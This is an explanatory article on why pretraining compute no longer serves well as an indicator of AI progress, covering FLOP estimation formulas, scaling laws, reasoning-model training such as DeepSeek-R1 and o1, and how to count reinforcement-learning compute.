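# Measuring AI progress by compute when pretraining is no longer most of it

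## What pretraining compute measured and what reasoning models added

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. For about a decade it has been the main indicator of AI progress. Researchers plot it over time, forecasters extrapolate the trend, and some governance measures apply only to models trained with more than a set amount. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* warns that those measures may become less effective as developers shift compute from training models to running them.

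Training compute for language models used to consist almost entirely of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. In September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, the model that popularized the term "reasoning model". A reasoning model writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. It learns to do this through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful attempts. A pretraining figure leaves out both the compute used in that later stage and the compute used to write the intermediate steps.

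### One model through four stages

DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is the easiest reasoning model to follow because DeepSeek published far more about its training than OpenAI did about o1's. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) covers the pretraining, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) covers the rest.

DeepSeek pretrained a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The resulting model continues text fluently but does not yet reliably answer questions, and may follow a question with more questions instead.

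Supervised fine-tuning nudges the model in the same way, but with far fewer examples, each a prompt with a good response. DeepSeek used about 800,000. It produced about 600,000 of these, all on reasoning, by having an earlier version of R1 try each problem several times and keeping the correct attempts. The other 200,000 covered tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation.

Reinforcement learning needs a way to check answers but no example responses. R1-Zero, a sibling model, shows this stage most clearly because DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without fine-tuning it first. At each training step, the model generated 16 complete attempts, or rollouts, at each of 32 questions. A program scored each attempt 1 if its final answer matched the known answer and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, it ran the code against tests. DeepSeek left out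 mathematical proofs because a program cannot easily check them.

The training procedure then scores each attempt by subtracting the group's mean reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The update then makes the tokens in the successes more probable and those in the failures less probable. Leaving aside a second reward for correct formatting, if all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's score on the AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew much longer, although the reward did not depend on length.

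The full R1 went through a longer sequence: a few thousand fine-tuning examples, reinforcement learning, the 800,000 examples, then more reinforcement learning.

Inference is running the finished model. The parameters no longer change, and the compute required grows with the number of tokens. R1 uses fewer than 100 tokens on "1 + 1". It averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning on problems from 2024 mathematics contests, and more than 18,000 on the hardest.

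DeepSeek also turned the same base model into an ordinary chat model, DeepSeek-V3. V3 scores 39.2% on the 2024 AIME and R1 scores 79.8%, although the two would rank equally by pretraining compute. The gap probably understates what the later training stages can add, because DeepSeek had already transferred some reasoning ability from an R1-series model into V3.

### Six operations per parameter per token

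Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out the shortcut that outsiders still use to estimate pretraining compute. Passing one token through a network takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, one to multiply by the parameter and one to add the result to a running sum. To learn from the token, the computer must then work backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much again, or 4 FLOP per parameter. Hence:

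pretraining compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

DeepSeek-V3 has a wrinkle that catches people out. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a part of the network, so that 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters do any work on a given token. Those 37 billion belong in the formula:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

With all 671 billion the answer would come out 18 times too high.

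The compute estimate can also be checked against the chip time used. Dividing it by the 2.664 million H800 chip-hours that DeepSeek reports for pretraining gives about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each chip. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's use of compute, puts the peak speed of the closely related H100 at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek's chips would therefore have run at about a third of their peak speed, a share known as utilisation, and Epoch gives 30 to 40% as the usual range for large training runs. DeepSeek used faster 8-bit arithmetic for part of the work, so the match is less exact than it looks, but the estimate is clearly in the right range.

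The shortcut omits one part of the computation, relating each token to all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues could leave it out because they mostly trained on passages of 1,024 tokens. Leaving it out is less safe for reasoning chains of tens of thousands of tokens.

### What the scaling laws claim

A count of operations is useful if it predicts something about the model, and the evidence that it does comes from scaling laws, which are curves that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. These curves predict the loss, a penalty that is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that comes next. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data and compute, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The exponent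 for compute is about 0.05, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a reduction of 11%. A hundred times the compute reduces the loss by 21%.

Kaplan's team also concluded that additional compute should go mostly into larger models. For ten times the compute, they recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and the data 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and found that the two should grow in equal proportion, so by about 3.2 times each. They attributed part of the difference to how Kaplan's team had measured shorter runs. Kaplan's team had planned every run for the same number of tokens and used losses from partway through, but a run stopped partway does worse than one planned from the start to be short. This made training on less data look less effective than it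 is, which favored larger models.

Their fitted curve has the form

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is a floor that no model can get below, the second term is the penalty for a network that is too small, and the third is the penalty for too little data. Spending everything on N leaves the third term untouched, and this is why the way a developer splits the compute matters as well as the total.

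To test the prediction they trained Chinchilla, a model with a quarter of the parameters of an earlier one, Gopher, and more than four times the data. Applied to the sizes that they list, the shortcut gives:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | 6 × parameters × tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 8.6 × 10²³ |
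| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ |

(Hoffmann and colleagues put Gopher's compute at 5.76 × 10²³, about 14% above the shortcut's estimate. Errors of that size rarely matter when models differ by factors of ten.) On a large range of tests, Chinchilla beat all the others, including Megatron-Turing NLG, which used nearly one and a half times as much compute. So even in 2022, before there were reasoning models, ranking two models by compute could put them in the wrong order.

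*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed part of the original data and re-examined the parametric fit and its confidence intervals. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem, because different experimental set-ups yield different slopes. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimizing loss at a fixed training budget. Developers have since trained smaller models on far more data than that ratio prescribes, accepting a higher loss for the same training compute in exchange for a model that costs less to run.

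### Why forecasters adopted the figure, and what it took for granted

Forecasters liked pretraining compute because outsiders could estimate it, either from two numbers that developers often published or, when they didn't, from the chips used and the training time. It also grew steadily. Epoch AI put the growth of total training compute at about 4× a year in 2025, or tenfold roughly every 20 months. Most importantly, models trained with more of it seemed more capable. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that the steps from GPT-1 to GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 100 times more pretraining compute, and that users could see the difference each time.

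None of this had to hold. The indicator relied on three conditions, which people seldom spelled out while they were true:

1. Pretraining was nearly all of the training compute.
2. A FLOP bought a roughly predictable gain.
3. Models spent similar amounts of compute on each answer.

DeepSeek-V3, released at the end of 2024, still used almost all of its training compute on pretraining. Pretraining took 2.664 million of its 2.788 million chip-hours, and an extension to longer texts took 119,000. Post-training, which covers both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, took 5,000, or about 0.2%, so leaving it out barely changed the total.

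The predictable gain from more pretraining compute was always an approximation. It held for the loss, and for developers who used similar methods and divided their compute sensibly between model size and training data. Chinchilla, for example, outperformed Gopher with about the same compute because it was a smaller model trained on more data. Still, an error of roughly a factor of two is tolerable in an indicator that rises fourfold every year.

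Models never used strictly equal compute per answer either. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models without reasoning training also write more on harder problems. Larger models also use more compute per token, but this did little to distort training compute as an indicator, because larger models usually had more training compute as well. Treating compute per answer as equal worked mainly because extra inference compute improved results so little. DeepSeek's researchers report that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, solved 9.3% of the 2024 AIME problems with one attempt at each. Taking the most common answer out of 64 attempts raised this to 13.4%. Few people would pay 64 times the price for four percentage points, so it was reasonable to score each model on a single short answer and attribute the differences to training.

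### The o1 launch charts

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which announced o1 on 12 September 2024, includes two plots of o1's accuracy on the AIME, with one attempt per problem, against compute on a logarithmic scale. One plot varies "train-time compute", by which OpenAI means the amount of reinforcement learning, and the other varies "test-time compute", the amount the model uses while answering. In both plots the points rise along a fairly straight line, so each doubling of compute adds about the same number of percentage points.

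OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes. Ord infers that each axis covers almost exactly a factor of 100, and a version OpenAI later published with relative values marked supports this. He reads accuracy as rising from about 33% to 66% in the reinforcement-learning panel and from about 20% to 80% in the inference panel, which makes the second line roughly twice as steep. The lines cannot stay straight indefinitely because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and Ord interprets them as the middle of an S-shaped curve.

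Epoch AI thinks "train-time compute" is unlikely to include pretraining in a later OpenAI chart of the same kind, which adds o1's successor, o3. The earliest version of o1 on that chart used a ten-thousandth of o3's train-time compute and still scored about 25% on the AIME, a score that a model with so little total training could hardly reach. If the figures included pretraining, OpenAI would also have had to build many copies of o1 with their pretraining cut short, for no obvious reason.

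Other groups have since found the same effects as the two panels, which would be thin evidence by themselves because they come from the company that sells the model, cover one mathematics test and have no units. *T1* (2025) describes an open research model and plots its AIME accuracy at five points in training, with limits on answer length from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. Accuracy rises with further reinforcement learning and with longer answers. R1 confirms the inference panel less directly because, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out, DeepSeek did not control how many tokens the model used on each problem. A group from Stanford and the University of Washington did control the length of the reasoning, in a model called s1 that needed only about seven chip-hours of fine-tuning. They shortened the reasoning by inserting the marker that ends it, and lengthened it by suppressing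 that marker and adding the word "Wait". Accuracy rose as the reasoning got longer.

The results in the reinforcement-learning panel violate the condition that a FLOP produces a predictable gain. The versions of o1 on that line presumably share one pretraining run, yet the best scores twice as high as the worst. Ord estimates that the first reasoning models used only about 1.01 times as much total training compute as their base models. A forecaster who knew the true total for o1 would have placed it 1% above its base model in compute and missed nearly everything new about it. A FLOP of reinforcement learning evidently has a different effect from a FLOP of pretraining, so the sum of the two no longer means what total training compute used to mean.

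The trend in the same panel also undermines, though more slowly, the condition that pretraining is nearly all of the training compute. The condition still held when the rest was only 1%, but the continued gains gave developers a reason to use more compute after pretraining, and they did. R1 and its preparatory work took DeepSeek 147,000 chip-hours on top of the base model, about 30 times what V3's post-training had taken. OpenAI used about ten times as much compute to train o3 as it had for o1 four months earlier, a comparison that almost certainly counts only reinforcement learning. When it launched o1, OpenAI had said that the limits on scaling this approach "differ substantially from those of LLM pretraining".

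The results in the inference panel break the condition of similar compute per answer, and better accounting of training compute can't fix this. Every point on that line comes from a model that has finished training, so its training compute is the same at 20% accuracy as at 80%. *o1 a technical primer* says the original scaling laws turned training compute into better predictions, while the new ones turn inference compute into better decisions. A test score now describes a model at a particular inference budget. OpenAI's headline comparison at the launch, 74% on the AIME for o1 against 12% for GPT-4o, already depended on that budget, because OpenAI had run o1 at its maximal test-time setting.

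## Testing whether pretraining compute still ranks the best models

The o1 charts show that pretraining compute fails as an indicator of capability within one family of models. We can check the wider field by listing the leading models by release date, with estimates of their training compute, and counting how often the model with more compute is also more capable. If the rankings by compute and capability mostly agree, the indicator still ranks models, even if the original reasons for trusting it no longer hold.

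### Estimating the compute

The compute column is harder to fill in because many developers no longer publish the numbers needed for the shortcut. Epoch AI keeps a list of models that it believes took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The figures below come from the mid-2025 version of that list, except Grok 4's, which comes from a later Epoch AI summary.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 | Basis of the estimate |
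|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 | chips and training time |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 | benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 | benchmark scores |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 22 | chips, training time and company statements |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 | company remarks about cost |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 3 | benchmark scores |
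| Llama 4 Behemoth | announced April 2025 | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 | parameters and data (preliminary) |
| o3 | April 2025 | no figure | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 7 | comparison with other models (speculative) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 24 | not given in the summary |

Several of these rows are useless for the test. When Epoch AI's researchers lack training details for a model, they fit a curve of benchmark score against compute using models whose compute they know, then use the curve to estimate the new model's compute from its score. A high score therefore produces a high compute estimate, so compute and capability will agree because of how the estimate was made. The method was also off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tried it on models of known compute, so the estimates for two models with identical compute could easily differ by a factor of three.

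Estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute depend heavily on the method. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 35% utilisation, that comes to between 1.1 × 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 5 to 24 times GPT-4's compute, while the benchmark method gives 3 times. A likely reason for the gap is that GPT-4.5 scored worse than its compute would predict. If so, the benchmark method underestimates the compute of such models, which are the ones the test should find.

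Epoch AI gives no training compute figure for o1 or o3. It doesn't infer reasoning models' training compute from their scores, because those scores also depend on how much compute the models use while answering.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

The clearest reversal is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Training compute had risen a hundredfold with each earlier whole-numbered GPT. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, yet beat it on many useful tasks such as coding and search. Training compute here covers the pretraining and post-training in the released model's final training run, but not experiments. The compute comparison is an inference because the exact numbers for both models are uncertain, but Epoch's researchers call it very likely.

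Their explanation is that most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, and reasoning techniques then made tripling the post-training compute at least as useful as tripling the pretraining compute. Suppose a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, as in Epoch AI's illustration for GPT-4.5. Tripling the pretraining would cost another $400 million, while tripling the post-training would cost another $4 million for at least as large an improvement.

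The new techniques also get more out of the same post-training budget. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that they allow a tenfold cut in pretraining with no loss of performance, so $20 million of pretraining plus $2 million of post-training would match the $202 million model. A developer could then add more post-training and outperform the older model at a far lower total cost. The dollar figures are only illustrative. Epoch's researchers guessed GPT-4.5's cost by comparison with Grok 4, which they put at around $500 million. The tenfold estimate is based on limited data and varies by benchmark.

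Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time to apply the new post-training to GPT-4.5, which should have produced a better model still. Scaling up reinforcement learning takes many experiments, and these run more slowly on a larger model because the model has to generate attempts at every task. People also have to design and collect a large supply of good tasks. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been consistently beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected a "GPT-5" as early as November 2023. (GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at one.) On this account, OpenAI scaled post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, but Epoch's researchers are unsure how much that mattered, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it into a small one.

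GPT-5's final training run took less compute than GPT-4.5's, but its development as a whole probably took more. Epoch AI estimates, from reported projections, that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute, which includes experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

Kourabi and Patel (2026) go further in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, written for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry. They claim that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training alone drove 18 months of improvement. They cite no source, and other evidence is consistent with the claim but doesn't settle it. Epoch AI treated GPT-4o as the base for o1 and the December 2024 preview of o3, but only as a working assumption. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* implies that GPT-5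 had no fully new base, but doesn't identify the base it used. If Kourabi and Patel are right, o1, o3 and GPT-5 all have the same pretraining compute, so the indicator could not rank them at all, which is a worse problem than a reversal.

### The largest models and the best ones

OpenAI's choice was part of a wider pattern. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, while the compute of the largest models was growing about fivefold a year. Fivefold annual growth compounds to a factor of 56 over that period, whereas a threefold rise works out to less than 1.6 times a year. A plot of only the largest runs would have shown a steep, steady climb, mostly in models that weren't the best available.

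Epoch AI cites Llama 4 Behemoth, a very large model from Meta, as a model that passed the threefold mark without clearly beating its best rivals. The example is marginal because Epoch's own list gives a preliminary figure for Behemoth of only 2.5 times GPT-4's compute.

xAI's Grok 4 is a better example. It used about 24 times GPT-4's compute and perhaps three times Claude Opus 4's. Yet according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, evaluators did not find it markedly better than Claude Opus 4 or GPT-5. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the publication that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result", and some observers suspect that Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements that other developers had made. GPT-4.5 may have had a similar problem before GPT-5 existed. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, believes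 OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a nickname for an update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A shortage of chips helps explain why the best models stayed so close together in compute. You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. Pretraining at 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly where the old pattern would have put GPT-5, would have needed at least 200,000 of them and probably more. That could have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when it also needed them to serve users and run experiments. (This account isn't independent of Epoch's: the author of the Transformer article also copy-edited Epoch's piece on GPT-5 and used it as a key source.)

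If most of the best models are within a factor of three of one another in pretraining compute, and many estimates are off by a factor of two, then their order by compute is partly noise. Differences in post-training, data and algorithms can also easily outweigh the real differences in compute. So the cases where a model with less pretraining compute beats one with more are good evidence against using pretraining compute to choose between leading models, but weak evidence that more pretraining has stopped helping.

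### The best score attainable at a given compute

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) looks for the effect of pretraining while allowing for differences in post-training. It estimates how well the best post-trained models perform at each level of pretraining compute, rather than comparing individual models.

Their main source is the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that tested thousands of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on a common set of benchmarks. They used about 5,000 existing results and evaluated about 2,400 more models themselves, the latest from March 2026. Their graphs plot each model's benchmark score against the pretraining compute of its base model, with compute on a logarithmic scale. Many developers post-train the same base model, so the points often form vertical columns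 of models with the same pretraining compute but very different scores.

Through the upper edge of these points they draw a curve that should have 98% of the models at any given compute below it. They don't use the single best score, because freak results are common. To place the curve, they penalize a model that scores above it 49 times as heavily as one that scores the same distance below. The total penalty is then lowest when only about one model in fifty lies above. The curve has an S-shape:

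attainable score = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + βz))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of pretraining compute, y₀ is the floor of the curve, L is its height from floor to ceiling, and a and β set its position and steepness. At 10²⁴ FLOP, a little under a third of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3, the fitted curves give scores of 83% on IFEval (following instructions), 56% on MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge), and 54% on the hardest level of MATH (competition problems).

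Zhang and colleagues do not allow β to be negative, so their S-curve cannot fall, and its rise is not evidence that compute still matters. The evidence is how well the curve predicts later models. They divided the leaderboard models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025, fitted a curve to each of the first three, and tested it on the next. The S-curve missed the intended 98% by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute, which is a real but moderate improvement. A set of steps, one for each range of compute, could go down as well as up and missed by 2.8 points, so preventing the curve from falling did not hurt its predictions.

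Zhang and colleagues provide more direct evidence of a rise. They often found that a base model with more compute scored below one with less, but the scores of the best post-trained models at each level of compute rose much more consistently. They conclude that compute predicts a model's potential better than it predicts its base model's raw score.

On four of the six benchmarks, the curve barely moved between periods. On MATH it kept rising, so a curve fitted to earlier models underestimated what later ones could score with the same pretraining. By the end of the data, the best 13-billion-parameter models could reach about 94% on MATH but only 52% on MMLU-Pro, where larger models kept their lead. Post-training has apparently improved mathematics much more than breadth of knowledge, so a forecaster who looks only at mathematics scores will underrate how much pretraining still matters.

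GPT-5 can beat GPT-4.5 without contradicting any of this. The curve describes a ceiling, and a particular model can score anywhere below it. Plausibly, GPT-4.5 had the higher ceiling but fell well short of it because it lacked the newer post-training, while GPT-5 came closer to its lower ceiling. The ceiling for reasoning tasks may also have risen in the six months between them. The leaderboard models also span a far wider range of compute than the leading models do. A factor of three is only about half an order of magnitude, which changes the ceiling so little that differences in post-training can easily outweigh it.

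The study is observational, which weakens it as a defence of the old indicator. Developers who can afford more pretraining can often afford better data and post-training too, so the study may attribute some of their effect to compute. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that compute is the only cause. The data also come mainly from open-weight models, while the most dramatic reversals involve closed ones. They fit an S-curve to closed frontier models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and it did about as well as a more flexible curve. But they could include only models with known compute, which probably rules out o1 and o3. They also acknowledge that a new kind of post-training could raise the whole ceiling at fixed compute. A forecaster would then need to refit the curve.

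### Pretraining growth in 2026

Pretraining may not have stalled at every lab. Kourabi and Patel say, without giving compute figures, that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained a great deal from scaling it up while OpenAI relied on post-training.

OpenAI returned to new base models in 2026. Before the release of GPT-5.5, codenamed Spud, OpenAI president Greg Brockman told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the model was "a new base" and "a new pre-train" drawing on perhaps two years of research. The Next Web reported the model's release in April. A new base model is not necessarily larger, and Brockman gave no figure for compute.

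GPT-6 Astra followed in September. OpenAI said it came from the company's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, according to Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer asked whether Astra was a new pretrain and how large it was. Brockman gave only the number of GPUs and declined to discuss the model's internal details. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, without a breakdown.

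The number of GPUs puts some limits on the total. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, identified them as Grace Blackwell chips. Each has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, two and a half times an H100's. At 35% utilisation, 100,000 of them would take about 66 days to match Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and about 132 days to reach 10²⁷. Either length is plausible, and OpenAI has not said how long Astra's training took.

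Chip supply no longer rules out a run of that size. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew 17-fold in two years, to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Astra's chips would be about a seventh of that by peak speed, whereas a 10²⁷ run at the start of 2025 might have taken up half of OpenAI's capacity at the time.

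If "largest" refers to compute, Astra's training used more than GPT-4.5's, as Epoch AI had predicted for GPT-6. But the increase could have come mostly from reinforcement learning, with little growth in pretraining, and nobody outside OpenAI can separate the two using a count of GPUs. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Astra has a published figure for pretraining compute. Weeks after Astra's release, Epoch still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, which means only that no newer model had a higher public estimate. For now, the test can only cover models through 2025. Extending it to Astra would require knowing how long the run lasted and what share of it went to pretraining.

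## Counting the compute of reinforcement learning

Splitting a compute total like Astra's between pretraining and reinforcement learning requires a formula for the reinforcement learning compute. The formula is simple, but it depends on the number of tokens in all the rollouts (the model's attempts during training), which few developers publish. Most of the cases below therefore mix disclosed figures with guesses. In the best-documented case, an outside estimate was at least ten times too high.

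### The cost of a token

Pretraining costs 6 FLOP per parameter per token, 2 for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass, and the text already exists. In reinforcement learning the model has to write the text first, and each token it writes takes a forward pass of its own, at 2 FLOP per active parameter. The training program then runs the finished rollout through the network and works backwards, which costs the usual 6. Hence:

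RL compute ≈ (2 × active parameters × tokens generated) + (6 × active parameters × tokens trained on)

Generating rollouts and training on them takes 8 × active parameters × tokens FLOP if the developer trains on every token exactly once. For example, a model with 37 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek-R1, might generate 512 rollouts of 4,000 tokens each, or about 2 million tokens. Generating them takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and training on them takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁷.

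Each token is passed forward twice because the program that writes the rollouts is often separate from the one that trains on them, and each has its own copy of the parameters. Nvidia's *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), which describes a family of open reasoning models, reports using one program to generate in 8-bit arithmetic and another to train in 16-bit. Cursor, which makes a code editor, generated rollouts for its coding model Composer 2 on clusters in the United States and Europe that had no direct connection to the training cluster. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the training program then repeated the forward pass, following a record of which parts of the network had handled each token.

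Some published estimates use 6 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 8, because they leave out generating the text. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* also uses 8, but counts 4 for generation, because DeepSeek's design makes that step unusually compute-intensive, and 4 for the backward pass. It omits the second forward pass, which would raise the total to 10. Differences of this size matter much less than errors in the token count.

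### Discarded and reused rollouts

The formula has two token counts because developers don't always train on what the model writes. A discarded rollout costs 2 FLOP per parameter per token and a reused one costs 6 more for each extra use:

| What happens to the rollouts | FLOP per active parameter per token generated |
|---|---|
| all discarded | 2 |
| half discarded, half used once | 5 |
| all used once | 8 |
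| all used twice | 14 |

Developers often generate answers that they never train on. Before training Llama-Nemotron Ultra, Nvidia had a smaller model try each question eight times and dropped every question it got right at least 75% of the time. Nvidia didn't train Ultra on those answers, but generating them still took compute. DeepSeek likewise dropped incorrect attempts when it made R1's fine-tuning examples. A developer can also drop a group of rollouts after scoring it, for instance when all of them succeed and the model can't learn anything from them.

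It is easy to tell when a training run doesn't reuse rollouts. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model generated 8,192 rollouts at a time, which DeepSeek split into 16 batches of 512. Each batch produced one update, so each rollout was used once. Nvidia made two updates from every set of 1,152 rollouts (72 questions with 16 answers each), but each update used a different half. Multiplying the number of updates by the number of tokens in the full set would overstate the tokens trained on by a factor of 16 for DeepSeek and 2 for Nvidia.

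### What the formula leaves out

The largest omission is attention, the step that relates each token to the earlier ones. As with the pretraining shortcut, leaving it out matters more as the text gets longer. Epoch AI calculates that in DeepSeek-V3, attention takes as much compute as the rest of the forward pass once about 5,000 tokens precede the one being written. For Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, this happens at about 50,000 tokens. Cursor's later rollouts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and their base model uses the same kind of attention as DeepSeek-V3. At that length, attention could easily take several times more compute than the 2 FLOP per parameter that the formula counts for writing each token.

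Some training methods also need extra forward passes. DeepSeek's method penalizes the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself. Measuring this drift requires running the earlier copy on every rollout, which adds another 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Scoring can also require a model. Nvidia used a 70-billion-parameter model to judge whether Ultra's answers matched the reference answers. Ultra has 253 billion parameters, so the judge would have added only about 7% to the total even if it had processed every token.

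For coding agents, the token count should include tokens read as well as tokens written. During a rollout, an agent opens files, searches the code and runs commands, and it has to process the results even though it didn't write them. FLOP estimates still exclude the work done by the computers that run these commands. Cursor gives each rollout its own virtual machine and manages hundreds of thousands of these in a single cluster, on ordinary processors.

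### From operations to chip time

Outsiders often know how long a developer used its chips and want the FLOP, or the reverse. The conversion is:

chip-hours = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

Everything here depends on utilisation, which is usually lower for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI article, assume 15 to 35% for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning and 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning. (Their appendix gives 1 to 10% for reinforcement learning instead, so even the assumption is uncertain by a factor of a few.)

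Generating rollouts uses chips less efficiently than training on finished text because a model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chips have to fetch the parameters from memory and do a small amount of arithmetic with them before the next token can start. Generating many rollouts at once helps, since one fetch then serves all of them. But rollouts differ in length, and toward the end of a batch the chips may be working on only a few long ones. Training on finished text has neither problem, because the whole text is available from the start.

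Suppose a job needs 10²³ FLOP and each chip's peak speed is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 25% utilisation it takes about 110,000 chip-hours. At 10% it takes 280,000, and at 3% more than 900,000. A FLOP count therefore understates how much of a developer's hardware reinforcement learning occupies. If a company divides its chip time evenly between pretraining at 25% and reinforcement learning at 10%, only 29% of the FLOP will be reinforcement learning.

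Utilisation also depends on which peak speed is used as the denominator. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining ran at about a third of the H800's 16-bit peak, as calculated earlier. Epoch AI gives 23% for the same run because it divides by the chip's higher 8-bit peak.

### DeepSeek-R1: the estimate and the later disclosure

Epoch AI made its estimate soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, when the paper said little about the scale of the training. It covers R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone. Epoch took the number of updates, about 8,000, and the average rollout length, about 4,000 tokens, from figures in the paper. The paper didn't give the number of rollouts per update, so Epoch borrowed settings from DeepSeek's earlier work, 1,024 questions with 64 attempts at each:

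8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 ≈ 2.1 trillion tokens

Epoch estimated that reinforcement learning used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, counting 8 FLOP per token for each of the model's 37 billion active parameters. That is nearly 20% of the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used for pretraining. Epoch called the settings it had borrowed for the estimate the biggest source of uncertainty, and thought it quite plausible that training used half as many questions as it had assumed.

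DeepSeek published the missing numbers later that year. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that Nature published a peer-reviewed, revised version of the January preprint. The revised paper gives 10,400 updates, each using 32 questions with 16 attempts per question, or 5.3 million rollouts in total. Epoch had assumed 524 million, about 100 times as many.

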